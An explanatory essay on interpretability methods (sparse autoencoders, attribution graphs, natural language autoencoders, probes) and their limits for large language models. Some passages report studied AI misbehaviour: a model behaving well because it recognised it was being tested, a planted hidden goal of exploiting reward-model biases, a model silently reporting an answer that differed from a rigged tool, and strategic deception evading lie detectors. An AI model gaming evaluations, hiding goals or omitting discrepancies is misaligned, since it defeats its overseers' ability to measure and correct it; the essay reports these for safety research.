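Some neurons have one clear meaning, such as the car detector in InceptionV1. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and proper names, depending on the context. If that neuron's activation is 0.7, researchers know the number exactly but can't tell from it whether the text mentioned a city or a date.

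In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that neurons with a single meaning seemed to be rare in large language models, which they explained by superposition. A network that predicts text can benefit from far more features than it has neurons, since recognizing almost any city, chemical or line of poetry might help it predict the next word. It can fit them in if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and the directions overlap, so that each neuron takes part in many features.

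In this model, an activation is the sum of each feature's strength times its direction:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, x₁ is how strongly the first feature is active, and w₁ is its direction, with length 1. If the Texas feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2, it adds 1.2 to one neuron's activation and 1.6 to another's. A later layer can read a feature's strength by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding the results, which is written h · w. When only Texas is active, this gives (1.2 × 0.6) + (1.6 × 0.8) = 2, the correct strength.

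Two features don't disturb each other's readings if their directions are at right angles, but a list of d numbers allows only d such directions. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. Two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√d. For the 8,192 numbers that Llama 3.1 70B passes between its layers, that is about 0.011, so a feature at full strength shifts the reading of an unrelated feature by roughly a hundredth of that strength.

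These errors add up when many features are active, although they partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. With 100 other features active, the typical error is about √(100/8,192), or 0.11. With 10,000 active, it is about 1.1, which is larger than the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since a sentence about Texas seldom also concerns knitting and tax law. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of features. With 1,000 features and ten active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations.

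Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

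### Three features in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. Let the features be cats, tax and chess, with directions 120 degrees apart:

cats = (1, 0), tax = (−0.5, 0.87), chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is polysemantic because its value is −0.5 for both tax and chess. The table gives the activation and the three readings for several combinations at full strength.

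| Active features | Activation | Cats reading | Tax reading | Chess reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cats and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature is easy to read when it is the only one active, because the other two readings are negative and a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero removes them. When cats and tax are both active, each reads as one half. When all three features are active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

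A cleverer reader could still recover cats and tax if strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active, because only those two at full strength give (0.5, 0.87). Mathematicians call this kind of recovery compressed sensing. But it requires knowing the three directions, and nobody has a list of the directions in a trained language model. Even a reader who knew the three directions could not tell the last two rows apart.

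### A better scanner would not help

A voxel also mixes signals, but the scanner causes the mixing. If two neurons with activities of 3 and 5 share a voxel, the scanner records something like 8, even though the two activities are separate in the brain. Finer resolution helps separate them. A 3-millimetre cube of tissue is one voxel in a conventional scan and 216 voxels at half-millimetre resolution.

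In a network with superposition, the mixing is in the network itself. When cats and tax are active, the two neurons contain 0.5 and 0.87, and there are no cleaner values underneath for a better instrument to detect. The recording is already perfect, so a sharper "scan" would not make the network readable. Even with more decimal places, the last two rows of the table would be identical.

A sufficiently fine brain scan would run into a similar problem. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of things, such as a particular picture during a particular task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, which found that the activity of a population of these neurons still contained information about the task after the researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for that information.

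Rigotti and colleagues argued that mixed selectivity spreads a few task variables over many dimensions, which makes more combinations easy for other neurons to read, whereas superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions. In both cases, recording every neuron doesn't by itself reveal what each one is for. The brain-scan comparison is misleading here because it suggests that the problem is blur, which is a fault in the instrument.

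### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to undo superposition. Researchers run a lot of text through a language model and save the activations from one place, usually a single layer. They then train a second, much simpler network to rewrite each saved activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. The second network has to learn both the directions and how strongly each one contributes to a given activation.

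The calculation has two steps. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of strengths f, one for each entry in the dictionary, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give an imitation, ĥ:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The function σ sets small or negative strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss:

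loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

The first part is the squared distance between the original activation and the imitation. S(f) is a penalty for using too many features, such as the sum of their strengths or the number of strengths that are not zero. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but worse imitations. Some versions have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions for cats, tax and chess, and its encoder takes the readings in the table and replaces negatives with zero. For cats alone, the strengths are (1, 0, 0) and the imitation is perfect. For cats and tax, they are (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the imitation is half as long as it should be and the squared error is 0.25. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths times λ, and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The correct strengths, (1, 1, 0), would reduce the loss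 to 0.2. But no encoder of this simple form can give the right strengths for every pair and also for every single feature, so an autoencoder can have the right dictionary and still give the wrong strengths for some activations.

Training does not label the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how this is usually done: a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and notes what they have in common. Researchers have labelled millions of features, and some of the labels are surprisingly subtle. Amodei mentions a feature for "genres of music that express discontent" and another for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively.

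Steering is better evidence than a plausible label because it tests whether a feature affects the output. The feature behind Golden Gate Claude passed that test. Features can also help explain a particular mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The researchers traced the features that led to its answer and found one for "ends in 91" that was active before Claude used the tool. It outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

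### Different dictionaries for the same activations

If networks are built from a definite set of features, a good method should find that set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for a list of features that was unique, complete and couldn't be broken into smaller parts. They compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

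Researchers began by inserting entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries improved the imitation of the network's activity, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made the imitation worse because they repeated information already there, many of them as narrower versions of an existing entry. In earlier work, for example, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, had split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text.

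Some entries in the larger dictionaries combined several entries from a smaller one, and the penalty in the loss helps to explain why. Take a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each coloured shape, so it uses only one. If S(f) counts active entries and λ is 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Training can therefore produce an entry for "blue square" even though it is less fundamental than "blue" and "square".

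To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. A feature for Einstein was largely a sum of features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They conclude that a bigger dictionary is unlikely to give a single correct list of features, and recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's parts, but a smaller one for someone checking whether the model is representing Einstein. A biologist can describe the same tissue by cell type or by molecule. The instability may also matter less at a coarser level. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which separately trained autoencoders learned different individual features, but the broader groups of directions those features occupied were reproducible.

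### The part that features leave out

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces activations perfectly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction, h − ĥ, in two Google Gemma models and one Meta Llama model. If the autoencoders' dictionaries were merely too small, larger ones should gradually eliminate this error.

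A linear formula applied to the original activation could predict about half of what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. This predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, as one would expect if it contained features that the autoencoders had not yet learned. The rest stayed roughly the same size in the middle layers however large the dictionary was.

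The stubborn part probably isn't made up of ordinary missing features. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on it, the results were less interpretable than those from the predictable part. Leaving it out made the language model's predictions worse in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise either. Replacing the simple encoder with a slower search for the best strengths reduced the stubborn part only slightly, so a limitation like the one in the cats-and-tax example can't explain most of it.

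Networks may not represent every feature as a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle, much like the numbers in the modular-addition network. A dictionary can cover a circle with several directions, but a list of seven separate days would not show that Sunday is next to Monday.

### Weak results in practical detection

An incomplete dictionary could still be a good tool for detecting lies or harmful requests, but Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that features from sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The difference was clearest for types of message absent from the training examples, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

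Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained classifiers on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as few examples or many wrong labels, where a dictionary of meaningful features ought to help most. Classifiers built on features sometimes beat ordinary methods, but adding them to the several ordinary methods researchers could already choose from gave no consistent advantage.

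Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained a similar result with an AI agent that investigated a deliberately flawed version of Claude. The flawed model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent find the cause. They revealed features for individual biases, including the chocolate one, but not for the general idea of exploiting the scoring system.

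A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what they are looking for, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might reveal something nobody had thought to label. This is a reasonable argument for sparse autoencoders, although the chocolate experiment was a search of that sort and the dictionary still didn't help. Anthropic continues to work on the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces a version that averages over a turn of conversation.

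### Networks trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent much of the mixing. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

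The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quoted text began, then copies the second neuron's value, which indicates the type of mark. When Gao and colleagues kept only this circuit and replaced everything else with average values, the model could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit, the model's performance collapsed.

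Another circuit provided a stricter test of understanding because it led to a prediction that no one would have made from a plausible neuron label. To decide whether a Python list should end with one square bracket or two, the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

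*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. In the sparse models it tests, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary comparison model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. Some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also had other functions. It was also hard to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them as interpretable.

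A sparse model may still help to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. They changed the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and added it to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They call this result preliminary, and they tried the method on only two tasks.

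### Turning activations into words

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the activation. Training improves both copies by reducing the average error:

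loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is the text and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers report the share of variation that survives the journey through English:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 10 and the text reduces the error to 3, the share explained is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text still misses 20% to 40% of the variation.

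This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and some early experiments produced garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their points. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was apparently using the ordinary meaning of the words.

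The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before Claude wrote any. The researchers suspected that the model's training data contained messages someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. The descriptions also helped the AI agent find the cause of the flawed model's behaviour, even when the agent had no access to the training data.

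### Checking the descriptions

The verbaliser's descriptions are also often wrong. One referred to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of Korean royal records, when the passage was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that title. A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can make a confident guess that goes beyond what the activation contains, whereas a sparse autoencoder has little capacity to invent such a detail.

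Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check claims in several ways. They compare claims about the text with the text itself, and they trust general themes more than names and quotations. They look for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true. They also delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims worsens it more on average, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any one claim is true.

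An intervention provides a stronger check. Claude was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Swapping a spider for an ant tested a stored concept in much the same way, but didn't require a written description.

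Claims about what a model believes are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. The descriptions sometimes suggested that Claude suspected it was taking a test, even though it had not said so. The researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and separately strengthened or weakened Claude's internal representation of being tested. The number of descriptions suggesting suspicion generally changed as expected. This is decent evidence that they reflect something real, but their number doesn't give the probability that Claude believed it was in a test.

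In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, where the correct answers were known. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. Its activations evidently contained information that it didn't use when it answered from the essays. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the essays alone, so the descriptions would add less for a model like that.

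Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims. Near the end of training, they had another language model reward statements that were true of the text and penalise false ones, which improved accuracy substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague statement is less likely to be false.

All the measures improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written. A description can help recreate an activation just by repeating the text that produced it, and an auditor would learn nothing new from that.

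The amount of text the method must generate also limits its use. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing one layer's activations for a 1,000-token prompt means generating half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried the narrower task of working out what a model had learned from additional training. Their descriptions of activation differences could reveal the purpose of that training before the model produced any tokens. For detecting a model that had become broadly misaligned, the descriptions worked better than a method that used only the model's outputs, but not as well as the best specialised methods.

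For some questions, reading activations may add nothing. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study that tested ways to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript.

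## Scale: how much of a network has been examined

A network computes activations faster than researchers can describe them in words or interpret them by other methods, so researchers have to choose which values to examine. Brain scanning makes this choice easier, even though a human brain has tens of thousands of times as many neurons as Llama 3.1 70B. The scanner condenses the neurons' activity into a picture by averaging it within each voxel, and these averages are informative because neighbouring neurons often have related functions.

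Researchers would learn very little from averaging neighbouring neurons in an artificial network, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling them along with their weights would leave the model's output unchanged, apart from tiny rounding differences. Without averages, a person reading one activation a second without stopping would need 73 years to read Llama's 2.3 billion neuron activations for a 1,000-token prompt.

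### Counting neurons and features

Olah could avoid this problem with early vision in InceptionV1, which has only about 1,000 distinct neurons because the network reuses weights across the image. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* estimates that this sharing often reduces the number of distinct neurons by a factor of 10,000 or more. At an hour per neuron, one person could study all of them in about six months.

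Language models also share weights, using the same neurons to process every token in a prompt, but Llama still has 2.3 million neurons when each shared neuron is counted once. A vision model can reuse its edge and curve detectors across photographs, whereas a language model also has to store facts about particular towns, people and programming languages. Superposition makes the neurons harder to examine, because an hour's study isn't enough to understand one that takes part in many features.

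Researchers therefore count features instead. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the model's concepts at most.

The share may be nearer 1%. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the sparse autoencoders behind the count. The largest had 33,554,432 dictionary entries and was trained on activations from one layer halfway through the model. About 65% of the entries were "dead", never becoming active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million. A few of the dead entries may just be rare, since one that responds once in 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of appearing in such a sample. Nobody has examined 12 million features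 by hand, which would take one person about a century of full-time work at a minute each.

Percentages of this kind also depend on a guess about the total, and Leask and colleagues' work suggests there may be no definite total, because larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones. One of Anthropic's checks used a list of known length, the London boroughs. Claude could name all of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60%, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a summary of the study. Many people write about the boroughs, so coverage of more obscure concepts is probably lower. This matters for safety because a dangerous tendency that appears only in unusual circumstances may also be rare in the text used to train the autoencoder.

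### How an attribution graph works

A complete list of features would still not explain how they produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing this process one prompt at a time. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram in which most nodes are active features and the arrows show how much each node contributes to another.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses features to predict what a layer's neurons will put out, given what goes in. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the activations at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the prediction is

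ŷ₃ = D(1→3) a₁ + D(2→3) a₂ + D(3→3) a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths of the features that read from layers 1, 2 and 3, and each D is a table of weights that carries one layer's features to layer 3. Training reduces the prediction error while penalising the use of many features.

On a small research model with 18 layers, a replacement using a transcoder with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The test was harder than ordinary text because it excluded tokens that the original had predicted with at least 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features, about 235 of which were active at each token.

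To study a particular prompt, the researchers fill in the missing part with error nodes:

e = y − ŷ

If the features produce 7 where the neurons produced 10, the error node supplies the remaining 3. The researchers also copy the original run's rescaling factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model. The error nodes, which nobody can interpret, guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

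With these values fixed, each feature's total input is a sum of contributions, each equal to the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight connecting the two. For example, "say Austin" might receive input from "Texas", with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and from "say a capital", with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4. If an error node adds 0.3, the total is 1 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.5, and "Texas" accounts for 40% of it.

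A short prompt can still produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert every contribution into a share of the receiving node's input, then add up the strength of all the routes from one node to another:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

A is the table of direct shares, A² covers routes with two steps, and so on. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", the route through Texas has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Nodes with little influence on the final output are removed by the software. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one graph of how the model completes an acronym:

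| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, with deleted nodes counted as errors. A graph small enough to read quickly therefore leaves out a lot.

Finally, people label the remaining features, group those that do the same job and test the proposed explanation on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for the Dallas question that shows the expected route through Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the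 two-step reasoning.

Addition was a more exacting test. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path worked out the last digit and others estimated the size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model's answer changed from 95 to 98, which makes sense if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The graph had correctly separated the two parts of the calculation but missed some details of both.

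### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify. The examples they published are from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say they describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

A trained researcher can spot the main mechanisms in a good graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. If unsuccessful graphs take as long to read as successful ones, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours before any testing.

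Many failures come from the frozen attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

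Error nodes can hide the explanation too. In one test, the researchers scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why. A replacement model trained on ordinary text handles unfamiliar text like this poorly, and people who want to get past a model's safeguards have reason to write it.

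A graph also shows only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question that are active by default and suppressed by a familiar name. To explain why Claude made something up about a person it had little information about, researchers need to know why those features were off. Researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. This method works well if researchers already suspect what is missing, but there are tens of millions of inactive features.

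Even a correct graph may not generalise to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature responded to only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Enlarging the transcoder improves its coverage but also increases the number of features that researchers have to recombine.

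### Newer ways of tracing

Some of these problems have shrunk since March 2025. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a method that explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds this information to the graphs. The method addresses the gap in the Aunt Sally example, where the interesting question was why the model attended to the earlier name.

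More people can also do this work now. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, later published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. With shared tools, groups can divide the work and check each other's graphs, though someone still has to read each graph.

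*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduces ACC++, a method that looks for the signals that make an attention head link one token to another. It needs only one run of the model and no replacement or patching, according to the conference version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. The researchers applied it to the much-studied task of working out who receives something in a sentence with two people. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt that three models answered correctly.

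The task had no single circuit, although earlier work had described one. The circuits changed with the structure of the prompt but fell into a small number of groups. Explaining a skill may therefore take more than one circuit, but a researcher could study one typical circuit from each group instead of thousands of separate ones.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which part of a network, at a chosen size, best reproduces the whole model's output. In a variety of language models, a small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next tokens. Researchers who only want to explain the most likely word may therefore have much less to examine than the full recording. But the relevant part can differ from one input to the next, and a safety researcher may be worried about a less likely word.

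### Behaviour spread over thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one output token. A model that reasons at length before answering may produce 5,000 tokens. Reading a graph takes a person one or two hours, so reading one for every token would take two and a half to five years of full-time work. Researchers would skip most of the tokens, since few involve an important decision, but they would first have to work out which ones do.

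A model can also make a decision long before acting on it. If it makes a plan at token 300 and acts on it at token 4,000, a graph for the later token may lead back to the words of the plan, but explaining why the model wrote those words requires another graph. For an AI agent, an explanation must also account for web pages, program outputs and random choices between tokens. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, says that most existing techniques work poorly on such behaviour, and these are the settings where developers most want an explanation.

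Researchers can sometimes narrow the search by looking for features that are always active in a particular context. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude with a hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. A researcher who inspected the features tied to the conversation format might have found it without reading long transcripts. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, which made the feature much easier to recognise.

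### Reading whole patterns

Researchers can also look for broad patterns across a layer instead of studying individual parts. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues argued for this top-down approach and borrowed openly from brain imaging. They called their reading technique "linear artificial tomography", after the scans used to image the body. The technique resembles an fMRI experiment in which a volunteer alternates between a task and rest.

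The researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They record the activations and look for the direction that best separates the two conditions. In the simplest version, they subtract one average from the other:

v = (average h when honest) − (average h when dishonest)

Suppose the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that v is (2, 0). A new activation h = (2.5, 4) scores h · v = 5. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1), scores 4, so the new activation is on the honest side. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both conditions. A voxel averages over neurons, but this method averages only over prompts, so it keeps each neuron's separate contribution to the pattern.

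This approach has since been useful on a leading commercial model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing being evaluated from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

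The result is evidence that the original score of 0% was too low, but the rate in real use isn't necessarily 8%. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and the DeepMind team considers it a core difficulty to show that reduced awareness of the test caused a change in behaviour. Coarse reading also requires researchers to name the concept first. They could look for awareness of evaluation because they already suspected it.

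Monitoring is a simpler use. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. A probe can check every token with little computation, so long transcripts are much less of a problem than for attribution graphs. Its reliability depends on the examples used to train it. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

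### Leaving the work to AI

If there are too many features and graphs for people to read, AI systems could read them instead. Labelling was the first large use of AI for this work. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well text that activated a feature matched the feature's proposed label, using about 1,000 activations for each of four features. The text that activated the features most strongly matched the labels well. But the researchers had picked features with straightforward meanings, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well labels fit the millions of other features.

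In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels for their attribution graphs but found human labels more reliable. They also tried to group features automatically but found no method that could handle all the groupings they needed, because features that belong together in one prompt may do different things in another.

By 2026, AI agents were carrying out larger parts of an investigation. One agent, for example, used natural language autoencoders to diagnose a flawed version of Claude. ACC++ automates a different stage by tracing and grouping circuits without a person inspecting each prompt. The DeepMind team counts investigations systematic enough for agents to perform among the field's achievements. These results are encouraging for narrow tasks, but none amounts to a survey of everything in a large model.

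The most convincing checks on such agents use problems with known answers, such as models with planted flaws, which lets researchers count the agent's correct findings and false positives. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by accident, so a good score could overstate how well the agent would do on an ordinary model.

Researchers can sometimes check a feature's label against every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which features were active. This exposed mistakes in labels that people had based on ordinary text. For example, people had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers have no complete list of refusals or lies to check in this way, and Ameisen and colleagues expected labels for features involving them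 to be worse.

Interventions and random controls catch other errors. An agent that claims a feature causes a refusal can test the claim by predicting what will happen when the feature is suppressed, then suppressing it. Heap and colleagues' comparison with random networks shows why a good automated score is not enough by itself. Two AI systems may also share a blind spot, particularly if the same model writes and grades a label, so people still need to inspect a sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses how to combine automated and human analysis and proposes guardrails for automation.

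### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Researchers disagree about whether a complete account of a large network is a sensible goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety and one of Zou's co-authors) and Laura Hiscott argued that it is not. They regard a trained network as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. They recommend starting with high-level patterns, as representation engineering does.

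Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends on how far a network's computations can be compressed. The modular-addition network could be summarised in a few lines of trigonometry, but it learned only one operation. Lindsey and colleagues, who study much larger models, partly agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott. Their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, which apparently only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe faithfully. They still think parts of that graph are worth having.

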